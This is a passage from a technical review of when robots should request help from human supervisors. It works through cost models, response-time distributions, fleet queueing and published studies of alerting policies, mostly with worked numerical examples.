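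For example, suppose an alert does 2 units of harm if the user is writing and 0.5 if the user is browsing, and the computer estimates a 70% chance of writing and a 30% chance of browsing. The expected harm is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 units. If a message loses 0.1 units of value per minute and the user would otherwise look in 30 minutes, an alert preserves 3 units, so the computer should send it. If the user would look in 10 minutes, an alert preserves only 1 unit, so the computer should wait.

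Robots could use both parts of this method. Interrupting a supervisor who has just finished a photograph is probably less disruptive than interrupting one in the middle of a hard one, so a robot with time to spare could wait until the supervisor is between photographs. An alert is also less useful when the supervisor is likely to look at the robot soon anyway.

The assumption of a steady loss fits robots less well. Horvitz and colleagues used it to simplify their calculations, though their general formula allows other patterns. An idle robot loses value steadily, but the robot in the worked case loses nothing for 30 seconds and then 100 units at once. The average delay is therefore a poor guide to what an alert would save.

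The published test covers only the method's estimates of urgency. One of the researchers scored the urgency of 200 messages by hand, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the computer's estimates. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the resulting alerts helped users.

### Warnings tuned to one driver

Horvitz and colleagues adapt the alert to what a person is doing, while Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues (2014) adapt it to how fast that person usually responds. In *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers*, they simulated a car that warns its driver when the time left to react falls below the 99th percentile of response times, so that only 1% of responses would take longer.

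For drivers as a whole, they used a lognormal distribution from earlier research, which puts the threshold at 3.3 seconds. (The paper misprints this as e^1.9, which is 6.7. The exponent should be 1.19.) For an individual driver, they assumed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The threshold is then the driver's average plus 0.47 seconds, or about 1.8 seconds for a driver who averages 1.31.

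In the simulation, more than 60% of warnings were false alarms with the common threshold, compared with 29.5% with an individual one. Fast drivers received most of the needless warnings under the common threshold. Individual thresholds helped less when a driver's own response times varied more, because a driver who is sometimes slow needs an early warning anyway.

The normal distribution leaves out the slow tail, so the result may be worse in practice than it looks. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (Rakhshan, Ray and Pishro-Nik, 2014) uses a lognormal distribution for each driver instead, and still reports a reduction in false alarms of more than 40%. The reduction shrinks as errors in the individual estimate grow. The researchers had not yet tested their model on data with several response times from each driver.

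Their definition of a false alarm also doesn't apply to robots. They count a warning as false if the driver's response time is shorter than the time available, reasoning that the driver would have managed without it. A remote supervisor may not know that anything is wrong until the robot sends a request, so a response within the available time means the request worked. A request is unnecessary if the robot would have recovered by itself.

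A new driver or supervisor hasn't yet produced enough data to estimate their own response-time distribution. In *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times*, Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and Ray (2014) start with the population average and adjust the estimate towards the driver's own times as they arrive. Their model also accounts for how much time the driver had, because drivers far from a traffic light often put off braking when it turns yellow. It uses a driver's responses at all distances to estimate how fast they would brake with only 1.5 seconds to spare. A robot's estimates need a similar correction if supervisors answer urgent requests faster than routine ones.

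The potential gain for robots can be calculated with two invented supervisors, C (μ = 3, τ = 4) and D (μ = 6, τ = 1), who both take 7 seconds on average to respond. In the worked case, a robot should ask C after 6.7 seconds but can wait until 16.7 seconds to ask D. Waiting until 16.7 seconds to ask C would raise the expected cost from 0.86 to about 2.2.

### Which rule should the robot follow?

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as asking for help when the robot has been stuck for 12 seconds. It needs no model of the supervisor, and people can easily predict what the robot will do. A threshold can also apply to a forecast. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes software for disaster-response robots that simulates many ways a mission might continue and raises an alert when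 the results meet conditions chosen by the supervisor. For example, the supervisor might choose to be alerted when a robot's chance of failing is high enough, but that chance alone doesn't show whether the supervisor has time to prevent the failure.

The second option is to require a certain probability of a timely response. For example, the robot waits as long as it can while keeping that probability at or above 99%, and asks at once if it can't reach 99%. This rule needs only the response-time distribution, whereas minimising the expected cost also needs prices.

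The next table gives each rule's expected cost in the worked case, first with three deadlines and then with damage that costs ten times as much.

| Rule | Deadline 20 s | Deadline 30 s | Deadline 60 s | Deadline 30 s, damage costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask after 12 s | 11.30 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 5.90 |
| Keep a 99% chance of a timely response | 1.54 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2.89 |
| Least expected cost | 1.54 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.27 |

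The fixed threshold performs badly when the deadline is short and makes unnecessary requests when it is long. At 30 seconds it does slightly worse than asking at once. The 99% rule comes close to the best result at all three deadlines, because the best lead time in this example doesn't depend on the deadline. However, the rule doesn't adjust to the stakes, and 99% isn't safe enough for damage that costs 1,000. A team that can't agree on these costs could reasonably use the rule with a different percentage for each kind of danger.

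All three rules decide only when to ask, whereas a sequential policy, like the one for aircraft, keeps making decisions afterwards. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that rules based on a set probability of conflict ignore the effects of delay, although it can be better to watch how an encounter develops before committing to a manoeuvre. If the robot learns nothing new while it waits and can ask only once, a sequential policy gives the same request time as the least-cost rule. It becomes useful when the robot can learn from events, including the supervisor's lack of response.

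Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supervisor has left the desk. With a single request, the lowest possible expected cost rises from 0.86 to 3.07, because an absent supervisor won't answer however early the robot asks. Suppose the robot can also call a colleague, at a further cost of 1, and that the colleague is always present and has the same response-time distribution. The best plan is then to ask the supervisor after about 8 seconds and, if the robot is still stuck and has had no answer, to call the colleague after about 16. The robot needs the second call in about 16% of events, and the expected cost falls to 0.99.

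Repeating the request to the same person, perhaps with a louder sound, helps only if that person is at the desk and missed the first message.

Being able to stop safely changes the best time to send the request more than repeating the request does. Suppose the supervisor is always present, as in the original example, and the robot can shut itself down without damage at the last moment, then wait for a recovery team at a cost of 10. The worst outcome now costs 10 instead of 100, so the robot should ask after 14.4 seconds instead of 6.7, and the expected cost falls from 0.86 to 0.58. If the shutdown takes 5 seconds, the robot has to begin it at 25 seconds, which also becomes the supervisor's deadline.

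### When the robot must act alone

Asking is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the request:

H · exp(−kL) · F(L) > c

The left side is the cost of the damage multiplied by the chance that the robot would otherwise stay stuck and that the supervisor responds in time. In the worked case, the condition fails once less than about 2.1 seconds of lead time remain, because the supervisor is then so unlikely to respond in time that the expected benefit of the request is less than 1% of the cost of the damage. Any delay in sending or carrying out the command makes this cutoff earlier by the same amount.

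A request may not be worth sending for a minor problem, even when there is plenty of time. With the supervisor and recovery rate used here, the chance that a request prevents damage is never more than about 50%, whatever the lead time, because an early request is probably unnecessary and the supervisor probably won't answer a late one before the damage is final. If the damage would be less than about twice as bad as an interruption, the robot shouldn't ask at all.

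The same limit applies to a safe stop, since a robot that can stop safely risks only the loss from stopping. If that loss is 1.5 and the loss from an interruption is 1, the robot should keep trying to free itself and then stop without sending a request. If no safe stop exists and damage regularly occurs within two or three seconds, the robot needs an automatic response or earlier detection.

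## What changes when one supervisor answers several robots?

The cost rule for a single robot assumes that the supervisor has no other robot to help. With several robots, a request may wait behind others, so the total delay is the queueing time plus the response time. This delay depends on how often each robot in the fleet requests help. Researchers have tested people with simulated fleets, but the queue calculations in this section use invented numbers.

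### How many robots can one person handle?

Two averages give a first estimate. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. While one robot works unattended, the person has time to help NT/IT others. The number of robots one person can handle, known as the fan-out, is therefore

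FO = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works for 70 seconds and then needs 7 seconds of help, the fan-out is 11. That assumes the robots need help in perfect rotation, each one just as the person finishes with the last. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time robots spend waiting (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

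With an average wait of 7 seconds, the fan-out in the example drops from 11 to 6.

A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise the robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait in 12 people who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy targets. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The 36% drop occurred at the highest level, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

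Only three people used each level of automation, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also counted a person as having lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing, which could include someone who was thinking. Waiting times also depend on the number of vehicles, so waits measured with four aircraft may not apply to a fleet of eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

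In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) describe a study in which 16 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end, and it was highest with four to six robots. People with eight could have left two of them idle, but only three participants used fewer robots than they had.

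### How long does a request wait?

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that averages such as neglect time leave out much of how vehicles behave. Their model uses probability distributions instead, and also accounts for the time an operator spends choosing which vehicle to help next.

Suppose requests arrive at random, one every 12 seconds on average, and the supervisor handles them in order of arrival. Handling time, S, is how long one request makes the supervisor unavailable to other robots. In this example, S has a mean of 7 seconds and a variance of 16.64 s², the same as the response times of the invented supervisor with μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 4. The arrival rate λ is 1/12 per second, and the fraction of time the supervisor is busy, ρ, is 7/12, or 58%.

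A new request first waits for the supervisor to finish any job in progress. It is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one, so the remainder of that job averages

(mean of S²) / (2 · mean of S) = (7² + 16.64) / 14 = 4.7 seconds

A supervisor who always took 7 seconds would have 3.5 seconds left on average. Since the supervisor is busy only 58% of the time, the average over all requests is R = 2.7 seconds. The new request then waits for the requests ahead of it. If the mean wait is W, there are λW of them on average, and each takes 7 seconds, so W = R + ρW. Solving for W gives

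W = λ · (mean of S²) / (2(1 − ρ)) = 6.6 seconds

If handling always took exactly 7 seconds, the mean wait would be 4.9 seconds. The slow tail therefore delays other robots as well as the one whose request takes a long time.

The average wait rises steeply as requests become more frequent, from 10.9 seconds with a request every 10 seconds to 32.8 seconds with one every 8 seconds. If requests come every 7 seconds or more often, the queue keeps growing. With a request every 10 seconds, the supervisor is busy 70% of the time. According to earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, operators' performance suffers above that level.

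The tail of the total delay grows even more than its mean. In the single-robot example, the best lead time was 23.3 seconds, and 0.6% of responses took longer. With a request every 12 seconds, about 15% of requests take more than 23.3 seconds from arrival to the end of handling. Far out in the tail, cutting the share of late answers to a tenth takes an extra 25 seconds of lead time, compared with 9.2 seconds when a robot has its own supervisor.

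The formula suits a large fleet better than a small one, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't send a second request. The simulation that Gao, Cummings and Solovey describe in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* accounts for this by limiting each source of events to one open event at a time. Events can also leave the queue if nobody handles them soon enough.

### Noticing a request and handling it

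The calculation so far treats all 7 seconds as handling time. But if the supervisor takes an average of 4 seconds to look up from the photographs, those seconds don't keep them from helping another robot. Several requests can arrive in that time, and the supervisor may notice them all in one glance.

Suppose only the remaining 3 seconds, with a variance of 0.64 s², are handling time, and the supervisor clears every waiting request before returning to the photographs. A request then waits an average of 4.5 seconds before handling starts, and only 0.5 seconds of that wait comes from ordinary queueing. Waiting and handling together take an average of 7.5 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds when all 7 seconds are handling time.

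These two supervisors have the same response times when they look after a single robot, so an engineer can't tell from a one-robot log how many robots each could handle. The response time also ends when the supervisor starts to place a waypoint, and the supervisor may still be busy with that robot afterward. An engineer therefore needs to record when the supervisor turns to each robot and when they are free to help the next.

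### Who chooses the next robot?

Handling the quickest job first reduces the average wait. If one request needs 3 seconds and another needs 20, taking the short one first makes the long one wait 3 seconds, while the opposite order makes the short one wait 20. But if the robot that needs 20 seconds of help will tip over in 22, the supervisor has to help it first, because starting after the short job would mean finishing a second too late.

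In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested the quickest-first rule with 48 people, who each spent 15 minutes searching for victims with six simulated robots. Repairing robots was a secondary task. Half the participants saw the state of every robot. The others saw one request at a time, starting with the quickest repair, and had to resolve it before the next appeared. The software reported either 90% or 50% of failures.

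When reporting was reliable, people who saw one request at a time rated their workload lower (p = 0.010), but their robots came across fewer victims (p = 0.041). They also tended to choose robots from the camera pictures instead. More reliable reporting increased the number of repairs, but Chien and colleagues report no such effect for the type of display. Hiding the other requests may therefore save the supervisor some effort, but this experiment gives little reason to expect more repairs.

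Crandall and colleagues tried a more elaborate rule, using a computer model to work out which robots to help first in each minute of the maze task. The model predicted that following this rule would add nearly three points to the score with eight robots. Twelve new participants did the task three times, once choosing robots themselves, once with the model's suggestions highlighted, and once with the computer choosing. Scores did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.61).

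Interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer chose the robot than when people did, apparently because people needed time to understand the situation of a robot they hadn't picked. In the invented example, where the queue is busy, adding 1.6 seconds to every handling time doubles the mean wait, from 6.6 to 13.3 seconds. Small changes in equipment could also make the model's predictions inaccurate. A more sensitive mouse wheel did so by cutting the time for one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15.

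Gao and colleagues also compared suggestions with forced switches, but a timer triggered their alerts, not a robot in trouble. Forty-eight people worked in pairs with 24 simulated search robots. In one condition, a message and a beep suggested moving on after 30 seconds with the same robot. In another, the software also switched to a randomly chosen robot 5 seconds later. When each person had 12 robots of their own, the average times from a victim's appearance on camera to a mark on the map were:

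| Alert after 30 seconds | Time to mark a victim |
|---|---|
| None | 103 s |
| Suggests a switch | 88 s |
| Forces a switch | 129 s |

The alerts did not change how many victims the pairs found. Switching to a random robot also puts forced switching at a disadvantage, since the new robot might not need help. Still, both experiments support letting the supervisor decide. In the maze task, ignoring a good suggestion could mean losing a robot, because any robot still inside after eight minutes counted as lost. But that deadline was the same for every robot, and neither experiment included requests with their own deadlines, such as one from a robot about to tip over.

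### Sharing requests between people

With two supervisors, an engineer can divide the robots between them or put all the requests in one queue. If each supervisor has a separate queue with a request every 12 seconds, the mean wait is 6.6 seconds. Combining the queues reduces it to roughly 2.4 seconds, because no request waits for one supervisor while the other is free.

People who share robots also have to coordinate. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, pairs who shared all 24 robots talked for an average of 178 seconds per 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs in which each person had 12 robots. The pairs who shared rated their workload lower, but they did not find significantly more victims.

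A shared queue treats the supervisors as interchangeable. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, instead send each failure to the person with the highest expected reward:

A · (u(1 + q)/(1 + u) − w)

A measures how well the person's estimated abilities match the failure, and u measures how urgent the failure is. Both range from 0 to 1. The person's past speed, q, is 1 minus the ratio of their average repair time to a time limit. The last term, w, is their share of all repair time so far.

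For example, suppose an urgent failure (u = 1) suits two people equally well (A = 1). The person beside the robot has q = 0.7 but has done 60% of the repair work, so their reward is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25. A remote operator with q = 0.35 and 40% of the work has a reward of 0.675 − 0.4 = 0.275 and gets the job despite being slower. If the failure involves lifting something and the remote operator's A is only 0.5, their reward halves and the person on site gets the job.

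Genua and colleagues tested the method with ten pairs of people, who solved Sudoku puzzles while helping a robot collect medicines. Compared with random assignment, the method reduced the total duration of failures from 313 to 258 seconds and raised the share of failures resolved in time from 69% to 85%. The participants solved puzzles at the same rate with either method.

Random assignment is a weak baseline because it sometimes sends a remote operator a job that has to be done by hand. A simple rule that sends those jobs to the person on site might achieve much of the same gain. The pairs also had only one robot, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when several robots are waiting.

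*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking requests for attention from fleets of driverless vehicles by urgency. A language model receives a compact description of each vehicle's surroundings and planned path, then outputs an explanation of the situation and an urgency score from 0 to 10. In a test on recorded scenes with human-checked scores, 12.1% of the model's scores were too low or more than two points too high, compared with 13.6% for the best comparison model. No operators took part, and each assessment took an average of 4.4 seconds, which would reduce the lead time.

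Ranking requests by urgency shortens the wait for urgent requests but lengthens it for the others. Suppose a fifth of the requests in the invented queue are urgent, and the supervisor takes them first but always finishes the current job. Urgent requests then wait an average of R/(1 − ρᵤ), or 3.1 seconds, where ρᵤ is the share of the supervisor's time they take up. The others wait an average of 7.4 seconds. If exaggerated scores put 60% of requests in the urgent group, the averages rise to 4.2 and 10.1 seconds. The overall mean stays at 6.6 seconds as long as both groups take the same time to handle on average.

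### When every robot asks earlier

A robot that plans only for itself can reduce its risk by asking earlier, but in a fleet this can increase the risk for every robot. In the single-robot example, a stuck robot frees itself after 20 seconds on average, and the damage becomes final after 30. Suppose that robots across a large fleet get stuck seven times a minute. Every robot waits the same time before asking, and the supervisor handles requests in order of arrival. Each request takes 7 seconds on average, even if the robot has freed itself by then.

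| Robots ask after | Requests per minute | Mean wait in the queue | Help comes after the 30 s deadline | Robot already free when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7.0 | 20.9 s | 34% | 46% |
| 5 s | 5.5 | 8.2 s | 17% | 25% |
| 6.7 s | 5.0 | 6.6 s | 15% | 21% |
| 10 s | 4.2 | 4.6 s | 14% | 16% |
| 15 s | 3.3 | 2.9 s | 18% | 11% |

Asking for help immediately gives the worst result when robots share a supervisor, although it is the safest choice for a robot with its own. Waiting gives some robots time to free themselves before they join the queue. Of the waiting times in the table, 10 seconds leads to the fewest late answers, compared with the 6.7 seconds given by the single-robot rule. Even with a 10-second wait, help would come too late in 14% of cases, so this fleet needs another supervisor or more capable robots.

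Each robot still benefits from requesting help early. If one sends its request at once while the rest wait 10 seconds, its chance of getting help late drops from 14% to about 4%. This makes the other robots wait longer. With a request every 12 seconds, one extra request adds a total of W/(1 − ρ), or about 16 seconds, to their waits. An engineer could include that delay in the penalty for a request or have a central program decide which robots may send one.

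Supervisors may also learn to ignore alerts if robots request help early. When robots request help immediately, almost half free themselves before the supervisor checks on them. Only 22% of the requests come from robots that would still be stuck at the deadline, compared with 31% when robots wait 6.7 seconds. Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to alarms when only a quarter of them were real, though nobody has tested this with supervisors of robots. If robots withdrew their requests once they were free, the supervisor would make fewer wasted checks and the queue would be shorter.

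Fitting an ex-Gaussian to the total delays in a fleet's log can make the problem worse. Those delays include time in the queue, so the fitted τ would be larger than it would be for the supervisor's response times alone. Under the single-robot rule, every robot would then request intervention earlier, and the extra requests would lengthen the queue further.

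## What happened when robots chose when to ask?

In trials at CSIRO and Michigan State University, robots that chose when to ask for help did better than robots that followed simpler rules. Neither trial modelled how long the supervisor would take to respond. Other researchers include a human delay in their systems, but they usually assume its length, and their systems don't ask for help. The benefit of using a measured distribution of response times to time requests is therefore still untested.

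### A policy learned from past episodes

The policy that Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained decides at every time step whether the robot carries on alone or asks for help. Its inputs are the robot's recent speed, movement and explored area, the time since the last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. A neural network uses these to estimate the total reward expected from each option, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate.

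The network also predicts how well the robot will progress alone and how much exploration will follow if a person intervenes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the network to make these predictions improves the internal summary it uses to make the choice, although the choice doesn't depend on the predictions directly.

The rewards determine what the policy learns to value:

| What happens | Reward |
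|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a time step | +1 (otherwise −1) |
| The robot asks, a person intervenes, and the area grows by Δ | 1 + 10/(1 + exp(−Δ)) |
| The robot asks and a person intervenes, but the area doesn't grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes, and it stays stuck | +1 |

A successful intervention earns between 6 and 11 points, even if it adds very little area. Response time has no reward of its own. When an answer is slow, the robot loses only the steps it spends waiting without progress, and an unanswered request from a stuck robot earns a point. The rewards therefore don't discourage the robot from continuing to ask a supervisor who has left the room.

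Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained the policy offline, using recorded episodes rather than trying out requests on people. The 134 episodes came from the tunnel simulations in CSIRO's expertise study and supplied more than 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps. Offline learning can overrate actions that rarely appear in the records, so they used conservative Q-learning, which penalises high estimates for those actions. The study's participants received no alerts, so the policy had no human response times to learn from.

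The researchers compared the policy with three others. Under the threshold policy, the robot follows the 12-second rule and also sends an alert when it has explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Under the score policy, the robot asks for help when its predicted progress without help is below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help is above 0.2. The third, a contextual bandit called LinUCB, estimates the immediate reward of each option and ignores later consequences.

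In the simulations, the computer placed waypoints modelled on those of experts or novices:

| Policy | Area, expert help | Recovery time, expert help | Area, novice help | Recovery time, novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 m² | 70.5 s | 190 m² | 100.6 s |
| Score | 219 m² | 43.8 s | 205 m² | 63.5 s |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 38.7 s | 206 m² | 56.7 s |
| Learned, without the two predictions | 220 m² | 40.4 s | 199 m² | 45.7 s |
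| Learned, full version | 232 m² | 29.1 s | 217 m² | 41.2 s |

With expert help, recovery time fell by 41 seconds between the first row and the last. Because the simulated users always answered immediately, the learned policy must have asked when a waypoint helped more. The policy needed the two predictions to keep its lead, since without them it explored slightly less than LinUCB.

A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have recovered without it. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, so the interventions contributed to its progress.

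### Twenty people and a walking robot

In the physical trial, 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor course. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with alerts from the learned policy. Throughout each session, they also checked the labels on photographs.

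| Measure | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alert success rate | None | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts led to significantly more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. There were also fewer of them than threshold alerts (p = .042), and a larger share succeeded (p = .048). Participants did not trust the robot significantly more with the learned alerts or rate them as significantly more useful.

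Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session with the threshold policy, and about seven and four with the learned one. The learned policy therefore mostly removed unsuccessful alerts. With it, the robot explored 82 m² more despite slightly fewer successful interventions, perhaps because those interventions came at better moments or because it made fewer detours to needless waypoints.

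The improvement in success rate from 0.47 to 0.63 is harder to interpret, because part of it could come from the longer time between learned alerts. An alert counted as successful if an intervention and some progress followed before the next alert or the end of the session. Threshold alerts came every 35 seconds on average and learned alerts every 56 seconds, so a slow supervisor had more time to intervene successfully after a learned alert.

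The 3-second difference in recovery time was not statistically significant (p = .056). Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that people responded faster, because recovery time also depends on the waypoint. The trial also didn't include the score policy or LinUCB. The trial is good evidence that a learned policy can beat a threshold on a real robot, but the improvement can't be credited to a model of response times, because the learned policy didn't use one.

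### Would a response-time model have changed the requests?

A stuck explorer usually loses ground gradually. Suppose that it frees itself after 20 seconds on average, at a constant rate, and that every second it spends stuck costs the same. A request helps only if the supervisor answers before the robot gets free. The answer then saves the remaining time stuck, which still averages 20 seconds. With k = 0.05 per second, the average time saved is

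chance of answering first × 1/k

For the invented supervisor with μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 4 seconds, the chance of answering first is 0.72 and the saving is 14.4 seconds. If the supervisor always took 7 seconds, the chance would be 0.70 and the saving 14.1 seconds. Using the full distribution instead of a fixed time changes the value of a request by only 0.3 seconds, so it would rarely change whether the robot asks.

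The average response time matters more than the tail. A supervisor who always took 30 seconds would save the robot only 4.5 seconds, and many requests would no longer be worth the interruption. The learned policy might therefore improve if its training included even roughly realistic delays. The tail becomes important when the harm is irreversible. In the earlier example of damage after 30 seconds, a robot following the expected-cost rule asks for help 16 seconds sooner if it models response times as ex-Gaussian than if it assumes a fixed 7-second response.

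### Messages that allow for a reaction delay

Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, studied an assistant that warns a person about dangers the person can't see. In one simulation, the person lands a spacecraft among invisible danger zones, and in another they drive on a motorway where merging vehicles don't give way. The assistant gives instructions rather than asking for help, but it too has to speak early enough for the person to act.

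The delay is the time a person takes to hear enough of the message to know what to do, plus the time they take to react. The researchers count time in words, at about 0.3 seconds each. In "Shift right, car merging from the left side", the person knows what to do after two words. If reacting takes as long as two more words, the movement starts about 1.2 seconds after the message does.

The researchers based the two-step reaction delay on earlier research on drivers and used simulated people throughout. They trained three versions of the assistant by trial and error and tested them on the same simulated people:

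| What the assistant allows for | Successful landings | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 22% | 28% |
| Speaking time | 94% | 87% |
| Speaking time and reaction delay | 97% | 93% |

Most of the gain came from allowing for the time it takes to speak. Allowing for the reaction delay as well added a gain about as large as the variation between training runs, so that gain is less certain. Robot designers could likewise put the necessary action first in spoken alerts and the explanation afterwards.

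Hsu and colleagues also trained assistants for the landing task with reaction delays drawn from a normal distribution, then tested each one with a fixed delay. The next table compares one of these assistants, trained with a mean delay of 2 steps and a standard deviation of 1, to assistants trained on the exact delay used in the test.

| Delay in the test | Success, trained on varying delays | Success, trained on this exact delay |
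|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 96% | 94% |
| 1 step | 98% | 98% |
| 2 steps | 96% | 97% |
| 3 steps | 0% | 11% |
| 4 steps | 0% | 10% |

Success collapsed when the delay rose from two steps to three, a difference of about 0.3 seconds. Knowing the exact delay hardly helped, which suggests that the simulation left too little time for any message to work. The assistant trained on varying delays also spoke twice as often at three steps as at two, and the simulated people acted on only about 5% of its messages at three steps. Real people might start to ignore an assistant that behaved this way.

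In this task, an ex-Gaussian would have changed the predicted failure rate more than the decision about when to speak. With a mean of 2 steps and a standard deviation of 0.5, a normal distribution puts 2.3% of delays beyond three steps. An ex-Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, and τ = 0.4, puts 4.0% there. If delays followed the ex-Gaussian, the assistant would fail more often than the normal model predicts, but the results suggest that better timing would be unlikely to prevent those failures. A system that detected the danger earlier could allow for the longer tail by speaking sooner.

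### A delay the controller doesn't know about

*CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses human delay as a stress test. The robot carries a load behind a person who leads on foot and can sometimes pass where the robot can't. For each possible robot movement, the controller predicts whether the person will walk on, slow down, wait or resume over the next second. It then picks the movement with the best predicted result for both.

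Without an added delay, the controller succeeded in 98.7% of 300 simulated runs in which the robot had to leave the person's path. The best alternative succeeded in 97.3%, or four fewer runs. The researchers then delayed the simulated person's adaptation to the robot's movements by 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds without changing the controller.

The delays affected whether runs succeeded less than they affected how often the robot lost track of the person or stalled. Liu and colleagues report that their controller had the lowest rate of these problems at every delay they tested. This shows some tolerance of late responses, but each test used one constant delay, so the results don't show how the system would perform with a person who is usually quick and occasionally very slow.

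Replacing the constant delay with an ex-Gaussian would make the test more realistic but wouldn't change the controller's choices, because the controller doesn't model the delay. Even a controller that modeled a 2-second delay would need a longer forecast, because the person would start to react after the current one-second forecast had ended. The person also walks with the robot and never receives a request, so the results provide little evidence about how long a remote supervisor takes to notice a request.

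### Learning from help that comes too late

A supervisor's late interventions can also affect what a robot learns. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied robots that learn by copying a person who takes over when the robot makes a mistake. If the person takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on the road.

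The researchers describe delay by how much error the person tolerates. The person intervenes when

c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_w, a_w) > α

where c is the cost of each action in the last w steps and α is the tolerance. After an intervention, the person rates α from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has happened or can no longer be prevented.

A rating on this scale doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds. If errors add up at 0.5 per second, a person with α = 3 intervenes after 6 seconds, but at 3 per second the same person intervenes after 1 second. A high rating could mean that the person was inattentive or that the danger developed quickly.

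The method uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to an intervention should count as worse than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as tolerant during the first. The program learns from many such comparisons which states to avoid, including states where nobody intervened.

In a simulated motorway task with human experts, 34% of runs ended early in a crash or other failure, compared with 85% for a standard method that ignores delay. When the researchers replaced the experts' own ratings with the target tolerances they had set in advance, the figure rose to 58%. Rough information about lateness therefore helped, but accurate ratings helped considerably more. The benefit was smaller at a simulated junction, where the failure rate fell from 45% to 40%.

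To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers used a simulated humanoid robot, equal amounts of training data and a computer program as the expert. The program's delays were easier to control than a person's would be. The standard method scored 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay.

The human experts were also late without meaning to be. Zhu and colleagues report that the experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. The researchers did not time these delays, and there were no alerts to measure them from. The robot never requested intervention, so an ex-Gaussian model would have had no requests to time, and fitting one would have required different data.

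The finding still matters for policies like CSIRO's. That policy learns how helpful people are from what happens after they intervene. If many of the recorded interventions came too late, it could learn that help is useless in situations where earlier help would have worked, and stop asking for help there.

### Requests timed by busyness and trust

Earlier robots used other signals to decide when to approach people. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, a 2018 study, describes a robot that estimated whether people on a simulated manufacturing job were busy before it interrupted them. On average, it waited almost three times as long as a robot with random waiting times when people were busy, and about half as long when they were idle. A person secretly controlling the robot did much better, waiting about ten times as long as the random robot when people were busy.

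These are the robot's waiting times, and the robot estimated whether people were busy, not how soon they would answer. An ex-Gaussian could complement such an estimate if response times had separate distributions for busy and idle periods. The robot could then weigh a less disruptive moment against the risk of a late answer.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used trust instead. Their simulated robot picks objects off grocery shelves. For each object, it either tries on its own or asks the supervisor to steer the arm. The supervisor can also interrupt an attempt that looks likely to fail. The team earns 3 points for a successful attempt, 1 for a request and none for an interruption, and loses 4 for a failure.

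The researchers estimated trust from the behaviour of 33 people. The robot succeeds in 75% of hard attempts if nobody interrupts, which makes an uninterrupted attempt worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. People let the robot proceed with a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. If b is the probability that trust is high, the expected value of an attempt is

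1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b)

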